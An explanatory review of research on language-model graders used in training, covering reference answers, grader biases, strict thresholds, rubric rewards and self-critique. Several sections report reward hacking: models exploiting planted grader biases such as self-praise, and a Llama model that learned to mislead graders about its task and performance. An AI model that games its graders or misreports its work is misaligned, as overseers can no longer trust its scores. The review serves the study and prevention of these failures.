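A reference answer can matter more than the choice of model. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested this on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices. A program computed the right answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B wrote 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right. Three graders judged every answer with the reference, with the passages and database results that the system had retrieved, and with neither. J follows from the two error rates:

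| Grader | Also shown | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.58 |
| | Nothing | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.73 |
| | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.29 |
| | Nothing | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.76 |
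| | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 0.30 |
| | Nothing | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.20 |

The smallest grader with a reference did better than the frontier model without one. Retrieved material made no difference to Opus's J, probably because eight passages aren't enough to answer a question about hundreds of papers. Retrieved material did help when the answers came from a database query. Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers when it saw only the question and answer, 26.0% when it also saw the query and its results, and 0.8% with the reference.

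The overall scores hid most of these errors. With the retrieved material, Opus estimated the systems' average accuracy at 20.8%, which was almost exactly right because its false positives and false negatives cancelled out. In training, each verdict changes the weights separately, so the errors don't cancel.

These questions are an extreme case, since nobody could answer most of them from memory. Qwen3-14B was also grading answers written by another copy of itself, which may have made it more lenient. The gap should be smaller on questions that the grader can answer.

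### Why the grader has to be able to do the task

A grader without a reference answer can compare the output with its own solution if it can solve the problem. Otherwise it can only judge whether the output looks right, and the model being graded can learn to produce wrong answers that look right.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) shows how this happens with short Python programs. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs at a time, and a search kept the two with the highest scores as the starting point for the next eight. Half of each score came from tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which used a standard grading prompt from the evaluation tool DeepEval. A separate set of tests, hidden from the search, measured whether the programs worked.

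One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. With Opus as the grader, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The winning program merged (1, 2) and (3, 4), which do not touch, and Opus cited the line that did this as a reason for full marks. When Gozel asked Opus to solve the task itself, it succeeded in only one of three attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all three, and when it was the grader, only 4 of 96 programs got a high score but failed the hidden tests.

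A possible remedy is to make the grader solve the task and commit to an answer before it sees the output, then accept the output only if the two answers match. Gozel calls this commit-first judging and cites a measurement by Zhou. The grader accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it reasoned step by step while seeing the output, but only 1.2% when it committed to its own answer first.

Commit-first judging eliminated the problem on the interval task, where Opus happened to commit to a correct solution. On a duration-parsing task, which neither grader could solve, it increased the number of high-scoring but faulty programs from 37 and 41 in the two original runs to 50 and 75. One run ended with programs that scored exactly the same on the hidden tests as Opus's own faulty solution.

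The experiment covered only four tasks, and two were too easy to show any effect. But it suggests that before using a grader without references, a developer can check it cheaply by having it solve a sample of the tasks and marking its solutions against answers it hasn't seen. Gozel's check took twelve calls per grader and cost between 3 and 15 pence. Developers can't rely on the default settings of evaluation tools instead. In eight widely used tools, Gozel found 24 grading prompts for tasks with a right answer. None used commit-first judging, and nine told the grader to work through the problem when it could already see the output.

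### What a reference answer changes

A grader that is given a reference answer only has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, without working out the correct answer itself. *JudgeLM* (2023) reported that GPT-4 changed its scores and verdicts on most samples when it received reference answers. Gozel cites later work by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, who measured how much graders over-credit answers when they have no reference and found that supplying one improves agreement with human raters.

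How much a reference answer helps the grader depends on whether it is the only acceptable answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right outputs accepted and the share of wrong outputs rejected. J is twice that figure minus 1. On 500 pairs where a correct answer repeats the reference, the grader's J was 0.29 with no help, 0.70 with the relevant background knowledge, and 0.84 with the reference in place of that knowledge. On FRANK, a collection of article summaries with factual errors, giving the grader a reference summary did not improve its grading. A good summary can mention facts that the reference leaves out, and the grader marked correct sentences as errors.

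Incomplete references cause the same kind of error in grading short answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a reference-based grader that wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references didn't list every valid answer. A developer can therefore trust such a grader's acceptances much more than its rejections, as with a rule-based answer matcher.

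A gap in the reference material can also lead graders to miss errors. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether graders could tell that a cited document had been replaced by a newer one. The graders caught markedly fewer outdated citations when they were given an official record that lacked the replacement than when they had only the texts. Labelling the record as incomplete brought three of the four graders most of the way back to their texts-only performance, including their false alarms about citations that were still current.

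If no reference answer exists, a model can sometimes write one. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) examined the values that a model passes to external programs. All six graders tested improved when a model worked out the expected value before seeing the proposed one. However, a grader that follows one expected value may reject another that is equally valid.

A grader can be unsafe to train against even when it has the correct answer. Graders can accept empty or irrelevant text as correct, and a model can discover this weakness during training, as Lyu, Zhao and Qin show in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026). In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter grader that had the correct answers. The model exploited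 the grader, and its real performance collapsed. Penalising large gradients, which steers training away from solutions where a small change in the weights causes a big change in reward, prevented the collapse.

### Scores, comparisons and three biases

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues showed that strong graders agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). Researchers also found that graders' preferences depended on more than the quality of the answers. Graders with position bias tend to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, and those with length bias favour longer or more elaborate answers. Graders with self-preference favour text they wrote themselves, and later work linked this to how familiar the text is to the grader, whoever wrote it.

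Position bias is now small in graders that reason before they decide. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares graders on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs, by swapping the two answers and counting how often the verdict changes:

| Grader | Verdicts that change |
|---|---|
| Kev-4B, a small model that gives only a verdict | 38.6% |
| Anthropic's Haiku | 29.3% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 9.7% |
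| Graders that reason first | 1.4–2.6% |

Length bias is more persistent. On RM-Bench, another set of pairs, language models that write out their judgments lost 8.7 to 19.2 points of accuracy when the worse answer was more elaborate. Kev-4B lost 26.0 points. Scoring each answer separately cut its loss to 12.2 points, and giving it a reference eliminated the loss.

Grading prompts often include instructions against these biases, such as the instruction in *TrustJudge* (2025) to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. Changing the grading setup is more dependable for position bias, because a grader that sees one answer at a time can't be influenced by their order. A developer who needs comparisons can have the grader judge each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

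Using a grader from another developer avoids direct self-preference, but different models still make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one small grader made on HealthBench. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent.

Comparing answers in pairs also takes more computation than scoring them individually. Scoring eight answers takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) set each answer's reward to its share of wins against the rest of its group. Training took about six times as long as with single scores.

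When a grader gives each answer a single score, the scores often tie, and GRPO provides no training signal for a group of answers with the same score. Liu and colleagues reduced ties by averaging the possible scores from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the grader assigned to each. An answer with 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 gets a reward of 7.4, which ranks it above an answer with 90% on 7 and 10% on 8, which gets 7.1.

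Developers also need reference points to interpret a grader's scores. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, has its graders mark three control answers for every case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an essay that only repeats the facts. A grader that gives high marks to the last two isn't judging legal reasoning. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) defines each step of a five-point scale, from a clear falsehood to a fully truthful answer, and tests its graders on answers known to be right or wrong.

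### Size and reasoning

Small graders are cheap enough to judge millions of answers, but they are often inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores from two graders with 7 and 8 billion parameters correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.34 and 0.28) and were 9.5 and 23.0 points higher on average. The two graders agreed with each other more than with people, so their agreement would have been a misleading sign of accuracy.

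Larger models are generally better graders, but Gozel's interval task shows that a smaller model can do better on a particular problem. Testing the candidates on a sample of the outputs they will judge is safer than choosing by size.

A grader usually judges better if it reasons before giving its verdict. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter grader to copy the judgments of OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b, and varied how much reasoning it learned to write. Agreement with the larger model (on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance) rose from 79.9 with about 43 tokens of reasoning to 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with 982.

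This rule does not always hold. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, compared three grading prompts with human verdicts on only 48 tasks. The prompt that supplied a reference and asked for step-by-step reasoning did worse than the two that asked only for a verdict, one with the reference and one without. Zhou's figure for reasoning with the output in view also suggests that extra reasoning can lead a grader to justify an answer it should have rejected.

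### How strict the grader should be

A grader can report the probability that an answer is right, and the developer then sets the threshold for earning a reward. Raising the threshold rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that a strict threshold can teach a model to stop answering a whole category of questions, even though it still knows the answers.

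Yue and Vance trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in 814 runs. The models answered short factual questions without looking anything up, and could reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Answering therefore earned more on average than "I don't know" only when the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Each run used GRPO on 750 training questions for 120 steps, and Yue and Vance then tested the trained model on about 750 new questions.

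Five of the graders were open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters that were given only the question and the answer. At the usual threshold of 0.5, one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained models' answers. Many of these were wrong, and the models trained with it learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds until each grader accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers. The table shows the results for Llama on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people, places and works. A right answer scores 100, "I don't know" scores 50 and a wrong answer scores 0.

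| Grader used in training | Average score on new questions | Known capitals of former states refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reference | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with the reference | 85.9 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, usual threshold | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 50% | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 35% | 69.0 | 98% |

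In a separate test before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 former states, including the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia and South Vietnam. After training with the strictest version of the Qwen grader, it replied "I don't know" to 98% of the same questions. It still answered questions about present-day capitals.

The change came from very few examples. The 750 training questions included 17 about former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the grader rejected 11 of those 12. The grader had some knowledge of the subject. It gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but at the strictest setting an answer needed more than 98% to be accepted.

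The grader accepted one in twelve right answers about former states, so such an answer earned about 0.08 on average, compared with 0.5 for "I don't know". GRPO strengthens the contrast. If seven of eight replies to a question say "Rome" and are rejected, while one says "I don't know", the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and each "Rome" gets −0.38.

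To check that these twelve answers caused the refusals, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied another model's rejections, then changed only its verdicts on the twelve. Llama refused 31% of the former-state capitals it knew when the grader rejected none of the twelve, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all of them. They repeated the test with a milder grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Refusals rose from 5% to 90%, although the model abstained on only 6 to 8% of questions overall.

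Training Llama with the strict Qwen grader changed how often it answered questions about capitals much more than its ability to answer them correctly. When Yue and Vance prevented the trained model from saying "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

The trained models also distinguished more sharply between kinds of question than their graders did. One grader rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day states. After training with that grader, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones, so it had turned a difference in the grader's rejection rates into a rule about former states.

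Strictness alone explains part of the loss. When Yue and Vance used the answer key and rejected answers at random until the model abstained as often as under the strict graders, Llama still lost half the former-state capitals. The rest of the loss came from which answers the graders rejected. Their rejections did less damage in other categories, so the total number of known answers refused was about the same as with random rejections (25.5 against 26.6 per 100 questions). A developer who monitored only accuracy and the abstention rate would not see which category had disappeared. A majority vote of the five graders didn't help, because they rejected the same answers.

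Yue and Vance found a similar loss for questions of the form "In what country is X?" Llama refused to answer 83% of those whose answers it had known well, compared with 42% after equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

A model can avoid some of a checker's false negatives by changing the form of its answer, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, but rephrasing "Rome" doesn't help when a grader rejects it as the correct answer to a question about a former state. The model can then earn a reward only by abstaining, so the reward for abstaining, which was meant to discourage guessing, discourages correct answers.

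### How little of the grader's knowledge transfers

Yue and Vance tested whether a knowledgeable grader teaches a model which of its answers to trust. They compared trained models with untrained ones that followed a simple rule. They sampled 32 answers to each question and had the untrained model abstain on the questions where the answers agreed least, setting the cutoff so that it abstained as often as the trained model did.

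Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Those trained with Sonnet as the grader scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with a grader that saw the reference scored 1.0 above, but neither gain was clearly different from zero. The graders' knowledge corrected between 0.4 and 1.2 answers per hundred new questions beyond what training did anyway. Training mainly taught the models to recognise their own uncertainty without sampling 32 answers. Rewarding agreement with the model's own most common answer worked about as well as using the answer key.

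Rewards for wrong answers hardly transferred to new questions. On training questions, a grader accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other graders did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. Learning a wrong answer about one film doesn't help the model much with questions about another. But the model can use a question's wording to infer its category, and it controls the length and style of its own answers. In all eight runs that tested graders that rewarded long answers, the models also wrote longer answers to new questions as a result.

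The study is unusually thorough about cause and effect, but its scope is narrow. It covers models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, short factual questions, and graders that return a probability. Training adjusted a small set of added weights and penalised movement away from the starting model. Both lost categories came from the same dataset. Yue and Vance tried only one other kind of task, which was about refusals. The graders' rejections there did not concentrate on particular categories, so the experiment could not show whether blind spots transfer.

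Their advice, which is still useful for similar tasks, is to test the grader before training by having it judge answers that the untrained model gives consistently and counting its rejections for each kind of question. If it rejects most answers of one kind, someone should check them before the model learns to avoid that kind altogether.

### Training on rubric scores

For each criterion $k$ in a rubric, the grader returns $g_k = 1$ if the output meets it and 0 if not. When every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is

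$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of the criterion. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last earns 0.7.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a grader's score as

$$\text{score} = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon,$$

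where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reward the answer deserves, $B$ is bias and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Under GRPO, a bias that adds the same amount to every answer cancels out when the group mean is subtracted. A grader that marks everything 20 points too high can therefore be harmless. The bias that matters is the part that differs between answers to the same question, because the model can increase it by changing how it writes.

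In practice nobody can observe $r_{\text{true}}$, so Wang and colleagues added a known bias to a grader's score. An answer with a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise, got a bonus of 0.5. With the bonus, an answer that deserved 0.4 would score 0.9 and beat one that deserved 0.6. The team trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks with four biases each, and the model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs.

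The model began exploiting some biases much sooner than others. On an instruction-following task, it began exploiting favoured words at step 116, a favoured format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. The order matched how strongly each feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps. Favoured words were slightly more common in good answers, so ordinary training made them more common, while self-praise appeared more often in poor answers. The same relationship held for the three biases that the model exploited on HealthBench.

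Exploiting the bias also cost the model some of its ability:

| Bonus added in training | Instruction-following test | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| None | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Favoured words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Favoured format | 27.3 | – |
| Favoured tone | – | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise took the longest to emerge and did the most damage. These runs are better evidence of how exploitation develops than of how often it happens, because the bonus was larger and simpler than many natural biases and the "clean" score came from another language model.

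### Weak and strong graders in medicine and science

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used graders with their natural biases. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b grading its answers against rubrics. A panel of three frontier models from different developers applied the same rubrics as an independent check.

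Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, while the stronger grader agreed on 92.1% of each. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were mostly false positives, which made up 19.8% of all its verdicts in science.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the grader had newly credited and counted how many of them all three panel models rejected:

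| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker grader, most of the apparent progress late in training came from grading mistakes. On HealthBench, which none of the graders had used in training, the medical model trained with the weaker grader reached 0.293 at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the stronger grader kept improving and reached 0.316.

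The two graders made similar kinds of mistakes, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the grader gave credit for only some of them. In 35%, it credited something the answer implied or left out. Most of the rest involved answers that covered the right topic but didn't make the required claim. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones should prevent some of these errors, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

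### A wrong verdict or a bad rubric

A grader can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Suppose a rubric gives a medical reply one point for naming a suitable drug and one for saying when to call a doctor. A reply that does both but recommends ten times the safe dose earns both points if no criterion covers the dose. The rubric is at fault here, so a better grader would not fix the problem. It would only prevent mistakes in applying the rubric, such as giving the second point to a reply that never mentions a doctor.

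Mahmoud and colleagues separated these problems by having the same frontier models compare answers with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the frontier models preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger grader to those of the untrained model on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

When answers were judged without the rubric on a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics largely explain this pattern. It's much easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or on leaving something out.

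The judgments without a rubric came from models, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not check those preferences with people. But length bias would have favoured the trained model's longer answers, so it can't explain why the graders preferred the shorter ones. The evidence that the rubrics caused the decline is weaker, because the experiment didn't include a run with a more balanced rubric. The experiment also had only one training run for each combination of subject and grader.

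A developer can distinguish grader errors from gaps in the rubric by having an expert review a small sample. The expert first applies the rubric to answers from the trained model, and any disagreement with the grader points to wrong verdicts. The expert then compares answers from before and after training without using the rubric. If the new answers score higher on the rubric but the expert prefers the old ones, the rubric needs criteria for whatever got worse.

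### When the stronger grader is fooled too

Checking a small grader against a stronger one works only if the model being trained can't fool both. Liu and colleagues treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard and used its judgments to train graders of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a score immediately, while others learned to reproduce the larger model's reasoning before scoring. The researchers then used these small graders to train other models on general instructions and had gpt-oss-120b evaluate the results.

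Graders with and without reasoning looked almost equally good on existing answers. A 14-billion-parameter grader without reasoning reached an agreement of 87.8 with the standard, and an 8-billion-parameter grader with reasoning reached 89.3. But they led to very different results in training. Every model trained with a grader without reasoning eventually earned high rewards from that grader while its score from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger graders only delayed this decline. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised the 14-billion-parameter grader's agreement to 89.7 but didn't prevent it.

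Models trained with the reasoning graders got increasingly high scores from gpt-oss-120b, with a sharp rise after 700 to 1,000 steps. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the Llama-3.1-8B model had learned to mislead graders about the task and about how well it had done. Rewriting the grading prompt to warn gpt-oss-120b about this pattern did not stop it from giving high scores.

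The same outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 to compare answers, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's far more capable o3. Models trained from two other starting points did not reach that level, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the grader. The problem was not visible in the benchmark scores, but it was obvious to a human reader. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of the Llama model's outputs and found the same strategy in all of them.

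## Letting a model critique and grade its own work

A model can judge its own output without hired raters, a checker or a second model. But whatever caused a mistake, such as a gap in the model's knowledge, can also keep the model from noticing it. Developers use self-judgment mainly by having a model revise its answers, training it on its own critiques and preferences, or rewarding it for giving its most common answer.

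### Revision, self-made training data and majority votes

Critique and revision is a form of the post-hoc correction described in the first section. The model looks for faults in its own answer and rewrites it, several times if necessary, while its weights stay the same.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, turned such revisions into training data. Developers wrote a list of principles, the "constitution". A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against one of the principles and rewrote them, and the developers trained it to imitate the rewritten versions. In a second stage, a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle. The developers trained a reward model on these choices, together with human judgments of helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning. People still supplied the standard, and the model had to recognise whether an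 answer met it, which can be easier than meeting it at the first attempt.

In 2024, researchers at Meta and New York University introduced self-rewarding language models, which do not use a separate reward model. One model wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them out of five against written criteria. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest, and used the updated model to write and score the next batch. Because each round of training also changes the judge, both improvements in its judgment and biases can carry over to the next round.

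In majority reward, the model answers the same question many times, a program treats the most common answer as the reference, and every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1. Zuo and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 and called it test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because developers can use it on test questions whose answers they don't know. It needs no critiques or written criteria, but a program must be able to check whether two answers are the same, so it suits mathematics much better than essays.

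### When revision helps

Revision improves a set of answers only if the model fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Suppose there are $W$ wrong answers and $R$ right ones. The critic (the model in its reviewing role) flags a share $c$ of the wrong answers, and revision fixes a share $f$ of those. The critic also flags a share $m$ of the right answers, and revision spoils a share $s$ of those. The number of right answers then changes by

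$$W c f - R m s.$$

Take 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Revision fixes half of the errors that the critic flags. The critic also flags 10% of the right answers, and revision spoils 40% of those. The outcome depends on how many errors the critic catches:

| | Critic catches 60% of errors | Critic catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 6 | 2 |
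| Right answers flagged, of 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Wrong answers after revision | 17.2 | 21.2 |

The break-even point in this example is a critic that catches 32% of the errors.

Both critics are better than chance, with J values of 0.50 and 0.10. In training, a source with a small positive J still pushes the model in the right direction if its errors are random. A positive J isn't enough for revision, because right answers here outnumber wrong ones four to one, and a false alarm can immediately lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

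Whether revision helps therefore depends heavily on the starting accuracy. If 50 of the 100 answers were wrong, even the weaker critic would help, reducing the errors to 47, but if only 5 were wrong, the better critic would do harm, raising them to 7.3. As a model gets better at a task, false alarms must become rarer for revision to remain worthwhile.

More rounds of revision don't make up for a weak critic. If all the rates stayed the same, repeated revision would settle at about 12 wrong answers with the better critic and 29 with the weaker one. In practice, the better critic would probably leave more than 12, because it is likely to miss the same errors again.

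A developer can measure all four rates on a few hundred questions that have an answer key. The procedure being tested must not have access to the key, even to decide when to stop. If it uses the key to revise only wrong answers, it can never change a right answer to a wrong one, and the test will overstate how much revision helps when no key is available.

### Errors that a model misses in its own work

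A study that Jie Huang and colleagues first circulated in 2023 found that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their attempts sometimes made the answers worse (summarised in Song, 2026, *Cross-Context Review*). A later survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no successful self-correction using only feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

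If a model fails in this way because it lacks the knowledge to recognise the error, it should miss the same error wherever it appears. Tsui (2026), whose results Song also reports, tested this by placing identical errors in a model's own output and in text that appeared to come from outside. Models corrected errors in the outside text but left the same errors in their own. This self-correction blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, and the rate was similar across model families and sizes.

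The models could evidently recognise these errors, so much of the problem was that they did not apply that ability to their own text. The result doesn't cover reasoning models, which often go back over their work before answering. DeepSeek-R1, for example, learned to interrupt itself with "wait" during training that rewarded only the outcome.

Reasoning training does not seem to remove the problem entirely. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,872 pieces of step-by-step reasoning about sound recordings, written by six models. Two other models labelled each step as right or wrong, and people reviewed the disagreements and a sample of the rest. Zhao and colleagues then asked 11 models to find the faulty steps. Four of the six models that had written the reasoning judged their own less accurately than the other models' reasoning. The gap was widest for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B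 and Step-Audio-R1, which were also the two best open models at finding errors overall. The other two of the six, both weaker critics, did better on their own reasoning.

This comparison is less controlled than Tsui's, because the errors in each critic's own reasoning differed from those in the reasoning it was compared with. Strong models may make errors that are harder for anyone to find. The same data also show that answering well and criticising well are separate skills. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was fairly good at answering the questions, but it scored 42.1 as a critic, compared with 37.2 for random guessing.

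A model critiquing its own work can sometimes defend its original misunderstanding even after seeing the correct answer. Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, where a model answered questions and then critiqued its responses with the correct answers provided. They reduced the problem by making each critique give the correct answer and a verdict on the model's response before explaining the verdict. If the explanation comes first, the model can justify its mistake before it reaches the verdict.

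### Reviewing in a fresh session

If the problem comes partly from the model seeing the work as its own, a new session might help. Song tested this with 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each with five deliberately inserted errors. The same model then reviewed them with different amounts of information. F1 in the table combines the share of inserted errors that the review found with the share of its findings that matched an inserted error.

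| What the reviewer saw | Findings per item | Inserted errors found, of 5 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole original session | 5.6 | 1.4 | 27.1% |
| Whole original session and a first review | 5.5 | 1.1 | 21.7% |
| Original instructions and the finished item | 4.3 | 1.1 | 23.8% |
| Finished item only | 4.5 | 1.4 | 28.6% |

A review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but not clearly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). The second review produced nearly as many findings as the first, but a smaller share of its findings were right.

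Song's first version of the paper claimed a clear advantage over all three alternatives. Song then rechecked the records and found that in one of the three runs of single self-review, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output and excluded that run. All three differences would be statistically significant if it were included. The remaining records don't contain the raw output either, so the study only weakly supports any claim beyond the comparison with a second review.

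The experiment is also limited because the errors were inserted after the model had finished writing, so they may not be mistakes the model would make. A fresh session may make the model less influenced by its earlier decisions, but it runs on the same weights and can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Even the best set-up found fewer than three in ten of the inserted errors, and more than two thirds of its findings matched none of them, although some of those findings may have been real faults in the original text.

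### Training a model to criticise itself

Training can make a model a better critic of its own work if the training includes outside information. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow each step of a mathematical solution with a short critique and a verdict of 1 or 0. They first had GPT-5 criticise 10,000 of the model's solutions. A rule-based checker marked the final answers, and they dropped every solution on which GPT-5's verdict disagreed with the checker's. After further filtering, they trained the model to imitate the remaining 5,056 critiqued solutions.

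They then used GRPO with one reward for reaching the right answer and another for judging that answer correctly. They applied the second reward only to the critique tokens. Otherwise, the model could have earned that reward by writing answers that were easier to judge.

| Judging its own final answers | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating GPT-5's critiques | 11.4% | 98.8% | 0.10 |
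| After reinforcement learning | 42.6% | 89.8% | 0.32 |

The model became much less inclined to approve everything it wrote, but it also raised more false alarms. How much this improves revision depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. If 20 in 100 are wrong, and revision fixes and spoils answers at the same rates as before, it would leave 19.2 wrong with the earlier critic and 19.0 with the trained one, because the extra false alarms would cancel almost the whole gain. If 52 in 100 are wrong, which is close to the trained model's actual error rate on these benchmarks, revision would leave 49.3 wrong with the earlier critic and 42.9 with the trained one.

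These are illustrations, since Xu and colleagues did not have the model revise finished answers. Writing critiques while solving problems did not raise the model's accuracy, which was 48.4% with them and 48.5% without. The critiques can still help a reader find a faulty step.

Self-grading is most promising when checking is much easier than solving. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution takes a search to find but only a short calculation to check. The model wrote a solution, judged whether it reached the target, and received that verdict as its reward. At around step 200, the share of correct rewards fell as the model began to exploit its own checking. That share then recovered and stayed above one half, while the true success rate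 kept rising. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from solving just over 60% of puzzles to solving more than 80%. The version without instruction tuning improved with only one of the two checking prompts, so this kind of self-grading also depends on how well a model follows instructions.

Correct answers from an outside source can make self-critique useful even when the model's weights stay fixed. Hassell and colleagues had models write critiques while seeing the correct answers, then stored those critiques. For each new question, the prompt included the critiques from the five most similar earlier questions and a summary of general lessons. Across six models and seven datasets, this raised accuracy by an average of 8.1 percentage points over answering without any examples. Including earlier questions and their correct answers, but no critiques, raised it by 3.5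 points.

The gains were largest when earlier cases revealed a pattern. GPT-5's accuracy in predicting which of two books was in a particular reader's history rose from 52.0% to 73.2%. On technical medical statements it rose only from 70.0% to 73.6%, and some other models got worse. One medical fact seldom helps with a question about another, and the critic could not supply facts missing from both its own knowledge and the answer key.

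### How most rewards can be right when the majority is wrong

Majority reward uses no answer key and instead rewards a model's answers for matching its most common one. At the start of TTRL's training, only 37% of these majority answers were correct, but Gupta and Joshi report that 92% of the rewards were. Both figures can be true because, when the majority answer is wrong, any different wrong answer still correctly earns nothing.

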